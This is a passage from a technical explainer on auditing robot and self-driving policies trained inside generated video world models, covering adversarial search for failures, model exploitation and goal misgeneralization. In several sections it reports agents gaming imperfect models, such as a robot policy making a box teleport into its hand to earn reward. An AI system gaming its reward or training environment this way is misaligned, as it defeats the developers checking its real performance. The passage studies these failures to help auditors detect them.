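4. Change the noise in the same direction, with a correction that keeps it looking like ordinary random noise.
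5. Generate a new clip and repeat, 20 times for driving or 10 for robot arms, then keep the clip with the best score.

Seo and colleagues calculated a direction for the clip and applied it directly to the noise. This is a shortcut, because the exact calculation would have to work backwards through 50 generation steps, which was impractical for the driving model. The exact calculation was possible for the robot model, but it failed to raise the score, while the shortcut succeeded. They suspect that rounding errors built up during the exact calculation.

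The correction is needed because a model trained on ordinary noise can produce nonsense when given any other kind. The driving model, Vista, starts from 921,600 random numbers. Each follows a bell curve centred on zero, so zero is the most likely value for any one of them, but a draw of all zeros practically never happens. The length of the draw (the square root of the sum of the squares) is almost always within about two of 960, the square root of 921,600. StressDream penalises noise whose length falls outside this range. It also penalises patterns among the numbers and any spatial frequency that is stronger than the others.

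StressDream produces examples of dangers, but a guided generator could in principle also estimate their probability. *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026) analyses a sampler that multiplies the ordinary probability of each run by e^(βS), where S is a danger score and β sets the strength of the guidance. If a collision scores 1 and everything else 0, β = 9.3 is enough to turn an event of 1 in 100,000 into one in ten, and the formula gives the weights needed to recover the original probability. StressDream instead optimises for a high score and keeps the best result, so there is no sampling probability q(x) to divide by when calculating such weights.

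### A car that sometimes steers the wrong way

Seo and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated vehicle, where they could work out the right answers. The vehicle moves at 1 metre per second and obeys steering commands, except that at each time step it has a 20% chance of steering the opposite way. It fails if it enters a circle of radius 25 centimetres. They trained a small world model on pictures from 4,000 runs. Then they took 5,000 new pairs of starting point and command sequence, simulated each pair 10,000 times with the true rules, and labelled failure as possible if any of those runs entered the circle.

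StressDream detected most of the possible failures and seldom reported impossible ones. It missed fewer failures than drawing ten random futures for each case and taking the worst. Without the correction to the noise, the search reported many failures in safe cases. On a measure of how far the generated images strayed from the training data, ordinary futures scored 167, while steered futures scored 172 with the correction and 697 without it.

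That is good evidence that the correction works, but the set-up was much easier than a street scene. The noise had only 1,024 numbers, a purpose-built danger score replaced the vision-language model, and the researchers could use exact gradients. Their labels would also usually miss the rarest failures, since a failure with a probability of 1 in 100,000 has about a 90% chance of never appearing in 10,000 simulations.

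### Spilled coffee beans

The headline result comes from a test on robot arms. The researchers collected 100 recorded failures across six tasks, such as pouring coffee beans without spilling any. They gave a world model called Ctrl-World the starting images and the robot's real commands, and people judged whether the generated video showed a failure. Recall, the share of cases in which it did, was 54% with random generation and 94% with steering. Ctrl-World had received extra training on 100 to 250 recordings of each task, which included the kinds of failure the test looked for.

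Recall alone makes a worst-case search look better than it is, because it doesn't count false alarms. Steering also produced failures for some recordings that had ended in success. Seo and colleagues argue that these aren't necessarily false alarms, because a risky movement can succeed by luck. This is a fair point, but it means that the false-alarm rate on the real tasks is unknown. The 94% recall also can't be compared with a driving model's collision recall, because the driving test doesn't steer the model towards failures.

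For the second headline figure, the researchers fine-tuned π0.5, a general-purpose robot policy, on 40 successful demonstrations per task. One version gave every demonstration a weight of 1, and the other reduced the weight to 0.1 for any demonstration that StressDream could turn into a failure. In 20 runs of each policy per task, the policy trained with equal weights succeeded 39% of the time, and the one trained with reduced weights succeeded 71% of the time.

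With 120 runs per policy, chance would typically move the difference by only about six points, but the cause of the difference is less clear. The reduced weight applied both to how often a risky demonstration was drawn and to how much it counted, so each one had roughly a hundredth of the usual influence. Because the comparison was with equal weights, it shows that dropping risky demonstrations helps, but not that steering identifies them better than a few dozen random futures would have.

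Steering is also slow. A driving clip takes one to two minutes to generate on a high-end processor, and a full search takes about half an hour, so searching 1,000 scenes would take about 500 hours. Each search explores only noise close to its starting point, so an auditor who gets no collision from one start should try several more before drawing a conclusion.

### The model's own probabilities

A search can't find crashes that the model can't produce, which is why steering failed on the version of Vista without collision training. When a search finds no crashes, either the car is safe or the model can't produce them. One way to tell which is to run the search on a policy with a planted fault, such as a car that never brakes. If that search finds no crashes either, the lack of crashes with the real policy isn't evidence that it is safe.

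The probabilities also come from the model. *DiffTilt* distinguishes the unknown true distribution of plausible inputs from the learned distribution that the sampler tilts, and importance sampling corrects only for the tilt. Suppose the generated world has a step-out at one van in 20,000, when the real rate is one in 2,000. Even perfect importance sampling would then estimate the collision rate at 1 in a million, which is right for the generated world but ten times too low for the real street. More runs would make the estimate more precise without correcting this error.

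An auditor can avoid part of this error by taking the exposure rate from real recordings and using the generated world only to estimate the share of step-outs that end in a collision. The accuracy of that estimate still depends on how realistically the generated people react and how realistically the model ends each encounter.

### Impossible attacks and unavoidable crashes

A search returns whatever scores highly, even if it is no use to an engineer. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) found that adaptive stress testing kept returning crashes that the car could not have prevented. In nearly all the crashes from one test, the car was standing still well before the crossing while a pedestrian walked up to it. The search also kept finding the same crash.

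Corso and colleagues decided whether the car was to blame using Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules that defines a minimum distance and the proper response when the distance gets too small. They changed the reward so that a crash counted only if the car had broken the rules for long enough. Before this change, the car had behaved properly in most of the crashes. Afterwards, every crash included some improper driving, which in most cases lasted for more than a quarter of the run. They also rewarded paths that differed from those already found, to discourage repeats.

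The verdict on whether a test is fair depends on the assumed braking and reaction time. Corso and colleagues assumed braking at 0.7 g and no reaction time, because their simulated car had no delay. At 40 km/h, the rules then require a distance of 9 metres to a standing person. With a reaction time of half a second, they require about 15 metres. A person who appears 12 metres ahead is therefore a fair test if the car is assumed to react instantly, but an unfair one if it is assumed to take half a second.

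*RiskStage* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) searches for crashes that the test car could have avoided. The program inserts a hostile vehicle into a reconstruction of a recorded street and tries different paths for it. For each path, it tries escapes for the test car that combine changes of speed with sideways movement. An escape has to keep the car on the road, miss every other vehicle and be within the limits of how the car can move. The program keeps a scenario only if the car would crash on its recorded path and at least one escape exists.

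When the search considered only the hostile vehicle, 15.0% of the conflicts from 150 attempts had no escape. The full check reduced this to 1.0%, or 1 of 105 conflicts, and raised the share of attempts that gave a usable scenario from 60.7% to 69.3%. The scenarios were still difficult. Three driving models collided in 19% to 21% of them, compared with about 2% of the original scenes.

The published rule lets an escape begin as soon as the hostile vehicle starts moving, whether or not the car can see it yet. For the pedestrian hidden behind the van, an auditor should add a condition about when the car can see the person, as Ma and colleagues do for reactive encounters. An escape that depends on another driver making room also doesn't count, even though a real driver might do so, because the surrounding traffic follows its recorded paths.

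Xie and colleagues check plausibility with a physical limit. They took 9.43 m/s² from published braking tests as the most a car can manage, and 3.3% of their hostile vehicles exceeded it at some point. In an earlier generator called Challenger, 41.9% did. A similar limit for pedestrians would be how fast a person can start to run. If a generated pedestrian goes from standing still to four metres away in half a second, the auditor can reject the clip. The limit should be based on what a body can do, not on what people usually do. Validity labels like those in *WM-Cov* can record the reason for each rejection.

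Screening out unavoidable collisions is useful for finding faults in a policy or collecting cases to train it, but not for estimating a crash rate, because unavoidable collisions still injure people. If the car hits one person in 50 and half of those collisions were unavoidable, an auditor who deletes the unavoidable ones before applying the weights will report half the true rate. Auditors should remove artifacts for both purposes.

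## Testing what the agent learned in the generated world

A search can find a run in which a car hits a pedestrian, but the developer still has to work out what the policy learned that led to the collision, because that determines the right repair. More training in the same world may help a policy that handles rain badly, but it will reinforce a trick that works only in that world.

### Three explanations for one collision

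If a car trained in a generated world hits somebody who steps out from behind a van, it may be incompetent in new conditions. For example, it may have weaved and braked late because it had never driven in heavy rain. It may instead have exploited the model, if people in training faded just before impact and driving through them saved time. Or it may show goal misgeneralization, in which a car can steer and brake well but has learned the wrong goal. For example, it may have learned to keep pace with the car ahead, which always slowed beside vans in training but didn't this time.

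A badly designed reward can produce behaviour that looks like the result of a world-model error, so it is worth ruling out first. In one experiment in *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues, 2026), a four-legged robot had to push a cube into a goal. Under one training method, the robot learned to approach the cube and back off repeatedly, because this kept earning small rewards. This could happen even if the world model made no errors.

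Three runs outside the generated world separate the other explanations:

1. **Replay successful actions.** Take a run that succeeded in the generated world and send the same actions, from the same starting position, to a trusted simulator or a real robot. Replay only the few seconds that matter, because small differences build up.
2. **Let the policy act in new scenes where the intended goal and the suspected substitute need the same action.** This shows whether the policy can still drive when the pictures change.
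3. **Let it act in new scenes where the two goals need different actions.**

| Failure | Replayed actions | Goals agree | Goals conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incompetence in new conditions | Still succeed | Policy fails | Policy achieves neither goal |
| Model exploitation | Fail | Varies | Varies |
| Goal misgeneralization | Still succeed | Policy succeeds | Policy achieves the substitute |

The replay is needed because a policy can also fail in another simulator when the images differ from those it was trained on. Fixing the actions removes the effect of the policy's vision, so a failure suggests a problem with the generated physics or people. A policy can have more than one of these faults.

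### When a model ranks policies in the wrong order

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines exploitation through the ranking of policies. Let J(π) be the average total reward of policy π, with later rewards counting for less. A model is exploitable for a given task if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J_real(π) > J_real(π′) and J_model(π′) > J_model(π).

If generated pedestrians always jump clear, the model can wrongly rank driving straight past the van above slowing beside it. Average prediction error doesn't reveal this mistake, because a model that is accurate almost everywhere can still reverse the one pair of policies that matters. The error can also be high when the ranking is right, for example if the model underrates every policy by the same amount.

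The main theorem concerns models whose ranking of policies differs from the real one in any way. It excludes trivial cases, where either world gives every policy the same score. In all other cases, some pair of policies must come out in opposite orders, provided that the set of policies is rich enough. (Formally, it has to contain an open subset, meaning at least one policy together with every sufficiently small adjustment to its action probabilities.)

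The proof is based on how small changes to a policy affect its two scores. If a change raises the real score and lowers the model's, the policies before and after it are the reversed pair. If no such change exists, the scores always rise and fall together, and the two rankings must then be identical. This step is harder to prove, and relies on the score being a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities. Considering only good policies doesn't avoid the problem, because the theorem also holds among policies that score within any fixed margin of the best.

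The title is therefore justified, but the theorem guarantees only that a reversed pair exists. It doesn't show that the reversal is large or that training would find it. It also assumes finite numbers of states and actions, whereas a steering angle varies continuously.

To deal with size, the paper counts only reversals in which both gaps exceed a tolerance ε. Let δ be the model's worst error, measured as the largest total variation distance between real and predicted next states for any state and action. With rewards between 0 and 1, no reversal above ε is possible as long as the planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ) for discount factor γ, is at most

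H = ½[(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)].

If δ = 0.01, a reversal can't exceed about 0.8 points over 10 steps, where a policy can earn at most 10 points. Over 100 steps, which is ten seconds for a car that makes ten decisions a second, a reversal can reach about 50 points out of a possible 100.

The formula provides little reassurance about missing hazards, because δ is the model's largest error in any situation. If a person is certain to step out in even one situation and the model never shows it, δ is 1 and the safe horizon shrinks to 1 + ε steps. An auditor will learn more by directly comparing a policy that slows beside vans with one that doesn't, scoring both in the generated world and in a trusted simulator to see whether their ranking changes.

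### A box that jumped into the robot's hand

Amigo and colleagues trained a humanoid robot to grasp a box by its flexible handle and lift it off a table. The policy learned from scratch inside a video world model, and during training it found errors in the model that gave it high reward. When the robot moved its hand into a lifting pose, the box teleported into its grasp. In another run, the hand stayed well away from the box and drew it closer by what the paper calls an "invisible force". The teleporting may have happened because the recordings seldom showed the lifting pose with an empty hand, but nobody tested this.

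To find out where the model was wrong, the researchers ran these policies on the real robot, recorded what happened, and retrained the model on the old and new recordings together. Seven rounds of this added 4.4 hours of data to the original 16.5. In the examples they show, the box no longer teleports or slides towards the hand.

The final policy lifted the real box in eight of ten attempts, compared with seven for a policy that imitated human demonstrations. The paper gives no success rate for policies trained before the repair, so we can't tell how much the repair contributed. The repaired model is still imperfect, so any new policy trained in it needs the same check.

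This kind of repair suits experiments with a box on a table, but developers can't test a self-driving car on a real street if it drives through pedestrians. They would have to collect the corrections with a dummy on a test track or in a trusted simulator.

### Exploiting policies that still worked

A policy that exploits errors in its world model can still work in reality. In *PlayWorld*, Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026) trained world models of a robot arm handling objects such as a carrot and a towel, then used them to improve the arm's policies. In several runs with their baseline models, the policy partly collapsed into actions that made no sense in reality but earned high reward in the model. Even so, the resulting policies "often still transferred well to the real robot". The researchers suggest that the policies also learned something useful, and that the exploits did little harm because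 the situations that triggered them never occurred in reality.

That observation comes from an appendix, which gives no count to support the word "often", and the same paper contains evidence against it. A policy trained in a model built from human demonstrations tried to exploit failures that the model had misjudged, and the policy's real success rate fell. Yin and colleagues also found that long training could keep raising the score in the model while performance on the real robot got worse. They recommend stopping early, based on real trials.

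The policies in *PlayWorld* also had less freedom than the humanoid's. The researchers froze a policy that had learned from demonstrations and trained only a small network that chose the policy's starting noise. This probably kept its actions fairly close to the demonstrated ones and limited how much it could exploit the model.

Their explanation is much less reassuring for hazards. A box never slides towards a distant hand on a real table, so a policy gets no chance to rely on that behaviour. But people do stand in real roads, and a policy that has learned they are harmless will act on that the first time it encounters a person there.

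Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *WorldArena 2.0*, provide broader evidence that training in an imperfect model can improve a policy. They trained robot policies in seven learned world models, using three kinds of automatic reward on two simulated tasks. In all 42 combinations, the trained policy beat the starting policy when tested in the original simulator. Success at ringing a bell rose from 44% to as much as 75%, and success at adjusting a bottle rose from 55% to as much as 71%. Policies trained in the original simulator did better still, at 87% and 79%.

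Each score comes from the best version of the policy during training, chosen on the same test episodes that supply the score. If a policy improved at first and later learned to exploit the model, the published score would still be its peak. The results show that the policies learned something useful at some point, but they can't rule out exploitation.

The real-robot gains are much weaker evidence. Jin and colleagues gave each of three policies ten attempts at lifting a bottle and scored progress through reaching, grasping and lifting. Average progress was 10% for the starting policy, and 25% and 30% for two policies trained in world models. A robot can raise this score by reaching the bottle more often without ever lifting it. The pilot is encouraging, but none of its trials tested what happens when a person gets in the way.

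### Discounting or correcting suspect predictions

Developers can also try to make exploitation less rewarding. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, leave the world model as it is and cut the reward for clips that seem unreliable. Their rule is

new reward = (1 − αH) × old reward,

where H is a predicted hallucination score between 0 and 1, and α sets the strength of the cut. To train the predictor, they had the world model generate clips from recorded actions, then compared these with the real recordings for appearance, depth and motion, and also scored their image quality.

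On 50 clips labelled by people, the predictor scored the hallucinated clip higher than the sound one in 94% of pairings. A score based on image quality alone did so in 31%, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing.

The effect on policies is less certain. On two tasks with a real humanoid, success rose from 27 of 40 trials (67.5%) with the starting policy to 32 of 40 (80%), but chance could easily produce that gap. In one of three groups of simulated tasks, training with the default cut did slightly worse than training without one (61.6% against 64%), although a stronger cut did better than either.

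The rule would also need changing before anyone used it with penalties. Suppose the penalty for a collision is 100 points and the generated clip is badly distorted, with H = 0.8. With α = 1, the rule reduces the penalty to 20, so the agent gets the smallest penalties for the most distorted collisions. Reducing only positive rewards avoids this. The predictor, too, would need training on recorded accidents before anyone trusted it to detect a pedestrian who escapes too easily.

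Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *RENEW*, correct the model itself, using judgments about which of two short predictions is more realistic. Let ℓ be the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a sequence of events. The method treats the probability that a person prefers sequence A to sequence B as

1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ℓ(A) − ℓ(B))),

and adjusts the model until its probabilities fit the answers. The wording of the question is important. Someone asked which run through a maze is better may choose the one that cuts through a wall, because it is faster. Asked which is more realistic, the same person will reject it.

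*RENEW* needs fewer labels because it starts its comparisons where several copies of the model disagree. In 10 × 10 mazes, 1,600 labels raised the share of correctly predicted moves from 87.6% to 97.2%, compared with 93.2% when the starting points were random. But a program with access to the true rules supplied the labels, and the tests used only small grid worlds and simple control tasks. Bhamidipaty and colleagues measured the model's errors and uncertainty but didn't train a policy in the repaired model, so they haven't yet shown that the repair reduces exploitation.

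Disagreement between copies may also be a poor guide to missing hazards. If every copy learned from the same recordings without collisions, they may all confidently predict a safe ending, and the method will rarely select collision cases for comparison. An auditor can add these cases by hand.

### The coin at the end of the level

An agent can learn the wrong goal even if the world model is perfect and the reward is correct. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2022) showed this with CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, the only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end.

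During training, reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level earned the same reward, so nothing could correct the agent. When the coin was placed randomly in only 2% of training levels, the agent went for it far more often.

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization as keeping one's capabilities in new conditions while pursuing the wrong goal. Their formal version compares two explanations of the agent's path τ. One treats the agent as pursuing some reward function R, and the other treats it as a device d that follows a fixed rule:

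p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) × η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) × η(d).

Here η is the prior probability of each reward function or device. A policy shows goal misgeneralization if it earns little reward in the new conditions and p_agent is higher than p_device on average.

In a small grid world, calculating the probability that an agent was goal-directed separated agents with a wrong goal from incompetent ones. The probability was 99.99% for an agent that reliably walked to the place where the goal used to be. It was 7% for an agent that had memorised a route and got stuck when its starting point moved. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger worlds, so an audit of a driving policy needs a behavioural test instead.

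Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, offer a definition that suits such a test. A system's goal has misgeneralized if, in the new conditions, the system is capable of the intended goal but its behaviour fits some other goal instead. Their main addition is the requirement of capability, which a system meets if it needs only a little extra training or prompting to do the task well, compared with learning from scratch. The definition doesn't require the system to represent a goal internally or to want anything.

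An agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order illustrates the difference. In training, it could follow an expert that knew the order. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which is incompetence. When they replaced the expert with a partner that always chose a wrong order, the agent followed the partner smoothly and scored lower than if it had done nothing, although it could observe that it was losing points.

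Another of their experiments shows a risk of short training episodes, which are common in generated video. An agent had to collect apples and avoid monsters, and could pick up shields for protection. In training episodes of 25 steps, monsters were almost always present. In tests of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Training on episodes of 100 steps fixed the problem. A car trained only in clips of a few seconds could similarly learn a goal that fits only the first few seconds of an encounter.

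### A loss too small to correct

Rare hazards make wrong goals hard to correct. Suppose bystanders appear in 0.05% of training episodes, and a policy that ignores them loses 100 points in each of those episodes compared with one that stops. Averaged over all episodes, the loss is

0.0005 × 100 = 0.05 points.

If training stops once the policy is within 0.1 points of the best possible average, the policy that ignores bystanders passes. The tolerance may be unintended, because a batch of 1,000 episodes has a 61% chance of containing no bystander, and training on such a batch can't reveal the problem.

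Now suppose that the world model has an optimism bias and makes nine in ten of these collisions harmless. The average loss in an episode with a bystander falls from 100 to 10, and the visible loss over all episodes falls to 0.005. Bystanders would then have to appear in more than 1% of episodes for the loss to exceed the tolerance, compared with 0.1% if the endings were correct. A developer who doubled the number of bystanders without checking the endings would still be far below that 1%.

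If the developer includes more episodes with bystanders and then weights them down to their real frequency, the average loss returns to its original value. A fixed tolerance on that average can still hide errors in those episodes, so the developer needs a separate pass mark for them.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, study this problem in general. A policy's regret in a situation is the gap between the best average score that any policy could get there and the score that this policy gets:

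regret(π, situation) = best possible score − score of π.

Ordinary training maximises the average score over all situations. Minimax-regret training instead minimises the policy's worst regret in any situation. The paper proves that goal misgeneralization can still occur when training nearly reaches the best average score, but not when it nearly reaches the minimax-regret optimum.

In the bystander example, ignoring the bystander has a regret of 100 whenever one appears, however rarely that happens. If some policy has zero regret in every situation, any policy within 0.1 of the optimum loses at most 0.1 points in each situation, so the policy that ignores bystanders fails. It still fails if nine in ten collisions are harmless, because its regret is then 10.

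The minimax-regret guarantee covers only situations that the training program can produce, with the outcomes that the world model gives them. If bystanders never appear, or if every collision is harmless, ignoring bystanders adds no regret, so the training does not discourage it. The method addresses hazards that are rare in the generated world, but it does not replace checking that those hazards exist there and have the right consequences.

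In their grid-world experiments, the researchers compared random selection of training levels with methods that favour levels where estimated regret is high. Random selection led to goal misgeneralization. The regret-based methods were more robust, although they didn't always find minimax-regret policies. Regret is also hard to estimate, because nobody knows the best possible score in a new situation. If no policy has yet learned to stop for the bystander, a program that compares the current score with the best one seen so far won't detect that failure.

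### What the grid worlds support

No published experiment seems to have shown goal misgeneralization caused by a generated video world. The clearest failures in such worlds, like the teleporting box, are cases of exploitation. Goal misgeneralization does occur in grid worlds and simple games, where an agent can receive correct rewards, stay competent and still pursue a substitute goal that matched the intended one in training. In those settings, examples in which the two goals conflict can correct the problem.

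They don't show how common the problem is in policies trained on video, or how many conflicting examples would prevent it. The 2% that worked in CoinRun is 40 times the rate of bystanders in the example above, but we have no reason to expect the same threshold for a car. Many robot policies also start with knowledge from human demonstrations, which could make some wrong goals less likely and introduce others. Testing for the problem is reasonable, but it is too early to assume that a given policy has it.

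The difference between goal misgeneralization and exploitation can be small. Suppose stopping for a bystander loses one point for delay. As long as fewer than 99 in 100 generated collisions are harmless, stopping still scores better in the generated world, and a policy that ignores bystanders has failed to learn what that world rewards. Above that level, ignoring them scores better, and the model has reversed the ranking of the two choices. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* suggests treating goal misgeneralization as exploitation of a training-time model of the conditions in which the agent will work. That is mathematically defensible, but an auditor should distinguish the two situations because adding bystanders can correct the policy in the first and will only reinforce the error in the second.

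### Does the word "goal" add anything?

A sceptic can describe the coin experiment without mentioning goals. The coin's position changed between training and testing, so a feature that used to predict reward stopped predicting it. Machine-learning researchers have studied this for years under the name "distribution shift". On this view, the word "goal" suggests intention without adding information. It is also ambiguous, because an agent that runs to the right might be heading right, heading for the wall at the end, or doing something nobody has thought of.

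Goal misgeneralization is a kind of failure under distribution shift, as the objection says and both groups of researchers agree. But the narrower term lets researchers make predictions that a test could prove wrong. Langosco and colleagues tested whether the agent was heading right or heading for the end wall by making the wall passable. Distribution shift alone gives no basis for predicting which way the agent would go. In all 114 cases where it reached the wall, it went through and carried on right.

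The distinction also affects how dangerous the failure is and how to fix it. An incompetent agent tends to get stuck, while a competent one with the wrong goal can get much further towards a bad outcome, as the agent that followed the misleading partner did. The CoinRun levels varied a great deal, which made the agent skilful but didn't teach it to pursue the coin. For that, it needed levels where the coin wasn't at the end.

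The word is therefore useful when an auditor can name a substitute goal and correctly predict what the policy will do in scenes it has never encountered. If the prediction fails, "distribution shift" is a more accurate description.

### Scenes that separate the goals

To build such a test, the auditor searches successful training runs for anything that was nearly always true when the agent earned its reward. Each regularity suggests a goal the agent may have learned instead of the intended one. The auditor then designs a scene in which the two goals require different actions.

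| Possible substitute goal | Separating scene | Intended action | Action under the substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep pace with the car ahead | The car ahead passes a parked van without slowing | Slow down | Keep up |
| Slow beside white vans | A dark skip hides the pavement | Slow down | Hold speed |
| Brake only for people who are moving | A bystander stands still in the lane | Stop | Carry on |
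| Put the hand in the lifting pose | The box is 20 cm from its usual place | Reach for the box | Make the pose in the usual place |

These scenes should run on hardware or in a simulator that uses different software and, ideally, different source data from the generated world that trained the policy. If a hazard is missing or harmless in that world, a test there would miss the mistake again. A hand-built simulator such as CARLA works for the first three rows, as long as somebody scripts the people and the other cars. Testers can repeat the most important cases with a car and a dummy on a closed track, and they can test the fourth row safely on a real robot.

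Each separating scene needs a partner scene in which both goals lead to the same action. For the first row, the partner is a street where the car ahead does slow beside the van. Without these partners, the auditor couldn't tell whether a policy that drives past the van has the wrong goal or can't interpret the new simulator's images.

Suppose the auditor runs 100 separating scenes for the first row and 100 partners, with these invented results:

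| Policy | Correct in partner scenes | Intended action in separating scenes | Substitute action | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96 | 93 | 4 | 3 |
| B | 95 | 11 | 86 | 3 |
| C | 41 | 30 | 25 | 45 |

Policy A has mostly learned the intended goal, although seven failures in 100 may still be too many for a car. Policy B drives competently but follows the car ahead, which is consistent with goal misgeneralization. Policy C can't cope with the new simulator, so its results in the separating scenes are weak evidence about its goal. The auditor should go back to C's replay to check whether the actions that succeeded in training work anywhere else.

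To confirm the diagnosis for policy B, the auditor can apply the capability condition from Shah and colleagues. A developer gives a copy of the policy brief extra training on some separating scenes and tests it on others. If the copy soon slows beside the van whatever the car ahead does, policy B already had the ability but had learned the wrong goal. If the copy learns no faster than an untrained policy, policy B lacked the capability.

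Looking for the goal inside the agent is less reliable. An auditor could examine the critic, a network in many agents that estimates how much reward will follow from each situation. In CoinRun, the critic gave its highest values to positions beside the end wall, yet the agent ran through the wall whenever it could. The critic's estimates and the agent's behaviour differed from each other and from the intended goal of reaching the coin.

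The list of substitutes will also be incomplete. In one maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 cases, so it had learned to follow colour more than shape, although training gave it no reason to prefer either. An auditor should also change features that seem irrelevant, such as the colour of the van or the bystander's clothes, and check whether the agent's actions change.

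## Finding why a hazard is missing and repairing the model

Suppose an audit finds that people in a generated world almost never step out from behind parked vans. Collecting more video of step-outs would be slow, and wasted effort if the model can already generate them but a default prompt makes them unlikely. The auditor should find out where the hazard is lost before anyone retrains the model.

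### Where a hazard can get lost

A step-out can be lost at many stages before an agent meets it. Somebody has to record it, the developer's filters have to keep the recording, a caption has to mention it, and the network has to learn it. The sampler and the prompt then have to allow it to appear. The last stages are the quickest to check. An auditor can switch off prompt rewriting in minutes, whereas counting a hazard in the training data may take days and retraining may take weeks.

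In the table, "direct" means somebody has observed the cause suppressing or distorting dangerous events or failures. "Plausible" means published systems work in a way that could do this, but nobody seems to have measured the effect.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No collisions appear, even when the auditor steers towards one | Recording: drivers avoided nearly every crash, or the recording stops at the impact | Count the hazard in the raw recordings, and the seconds that follow it | Direct for missing crashes, plausible for early stops |
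| The raw recordings contain the hazard, but the training set hardly does | Curation: filters for quality, stillness or duplicates deleted it | Compare how many hazard clips and ordinary clips survive each filter | Plausible |
| The hazard appears unprompted, but requests for it fail | Captions leave it out | Read the captions of training clips that show it | Plausible |
| The service refuses the request | Content filter | Log every refusal by scenario class | Direct |
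| Streets look right, but distant people blur or fade | The background dominates the training loss | Measure the error inside boxes around people, then retrain a small model with more weight there | Plausible |
| The hazard disappears at high guidance or with the fast sampler | Guidance or few-step sampling narrows variety | Rerun the same scenes at each setting and count | Plausible |
| The hazard appears with the auditor's own prompt but not in normal use | Prompt rewriting | Save the final prompts, and rerun without the rewriting | Plausible |
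| Danger builds up, but nothing comes of it | The clip ends too soon | Extend the clip, or start it later | Plausible |
| The outcome is the same whatever the agent does | The model ignores the action | Keep the scene fixed and change the action | Direct, in simulated tasks |
| Each part of the hazard appears, but the combination fails | The recordings lack the combination | Test familiar parts in new pairs | Direct, in simulated tasks |

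The evidence is strongest for recording, where survivorship bias begins. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* points out that drivers and safety operators resolve most conflicts before they escalate. Seo and colleagues could steer Vista into a crash only after it had trained on collision videos. Recordings can also stop too early. In the simulated driving data behind *SAFER* (2026), a planning system that uses a world model, every episode ends at the first collision or traffic-light violation. A model trained only on such data would learn nothing about what follows an impact, such as a second car running into the first.

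Curation is harder to judge, because developers describe their filters but not what the filters delete. For *Cosmos 3*, NVIDIA turned 3 billion raw videos into 347.7 million training clips. It sorted clips into 20,000 groups of similar content, removed near-duplicates within each group, rejected static clips, and scored the rest for aesthetic and technical quality, with a stricter aesthetic cut-off later in training. Removing near-duplicates could delete a clip of a street with a foot showing past a bumper, because it looks almost identical to the same street without the foot. Rainy night-time dashcam footage is unlikely to score well for aesthetic quality. NVIDIA also gave extra weight to difficult subjects, which may have made up for some of the loss.

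To measure this kind of loss, the auditor runs clips known to contain the hazard, and ordinary clips from the same cameras, through each filter. If 15% of the step-out clips and 50% of the ordinary clips pass, filtering has made step-outs less than a third as common, relative to ordinary clips, as they were in the recordings.

Captions connect events to words. NVIDIA found that free-form captions were often accurate but left out important details in complex scenes, so it switched to a fixed form with fields for every subject and action. If a caption mentions the van and the houses but not the person emerging, the model can still learn that people sometimes emerge, but it won't connect the event with the words an auditor would use to request it.

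Content filters need little explanation after the accident tests by Lai and colleagues, in which Sora 2 refused 42% of requests.

A model may leave out small hazards because they contribute so little to the training loss. A distant pedestrian measuring 20 by 60 pixels takes up 0.13% of a 1280 × 720 frame. If the model's error on those pixels is ten times its error elsewhere, the average error rises by only 1.2%, so training does little to correct it. The loss for the accident-trained driving model gave road users extra weight, but the comparison with older models doesn't separate the effect of the weighting from the effect of the accident videos.

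Guidance is a setting that strengthens the influence of a prompt or rule on each step of generation, usually making the output less varied. Sometimes the rule itself excludes a hazard. *World Engine* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a traffic model whose guidance pushes overlapping road users apart, smooths their paths and pulls them towards the nearest lane. This makes ordinary traffic more realistic, but it would also tend to remove a crash between two other cars or a driver mounting the kerb. Few-step sampling could also lose rare events, because the compression that makes it possible barely penalises a model for dropping them.

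Many systems rewrite a user's prompt before generating anything. In one version of *Cosmos 3*, a language model expands the request and adds a negative prompt, a description of what the video should not look like. The default negative prompt lists shaky footage, poorly lit areas and "absurd character behaviors", all of which could describe a dashcam video of a drunk pedestrian at night. The language model is instructed to delete anything that contradicts the request, but if the request doesn't mention the pedestrian, it doesn't contradict the default text, so that text stays.

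These causes can overlap. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) traces three kinds of error to gaps in the training data: pictures the model can't reproduce, actions it ignores, and scenes that drift from what would really happen. It proposes showing the model relevant examples more often during training or, if there are too few, trying the action sequences on which the model is likely to be most wrong and recording the results. This is sensible in a simulator, but for hazards the most informative action may be driving at a person, so tests with a real car need a dummy and a closed track.

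### Familiar parts in new combinations

A model can fail on a hazard even when its training data contain every part of that hazard. *AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested world models on new goals in familiar settings. In one training task, Push-T, an agent pushes a T-shaped block into position. The recorded agents nearly always move towards the block when they are far from it. A model trained on Push-T performed poorly on Avoid-T, which has the same block and movements but requires the agent to keep away from the block.

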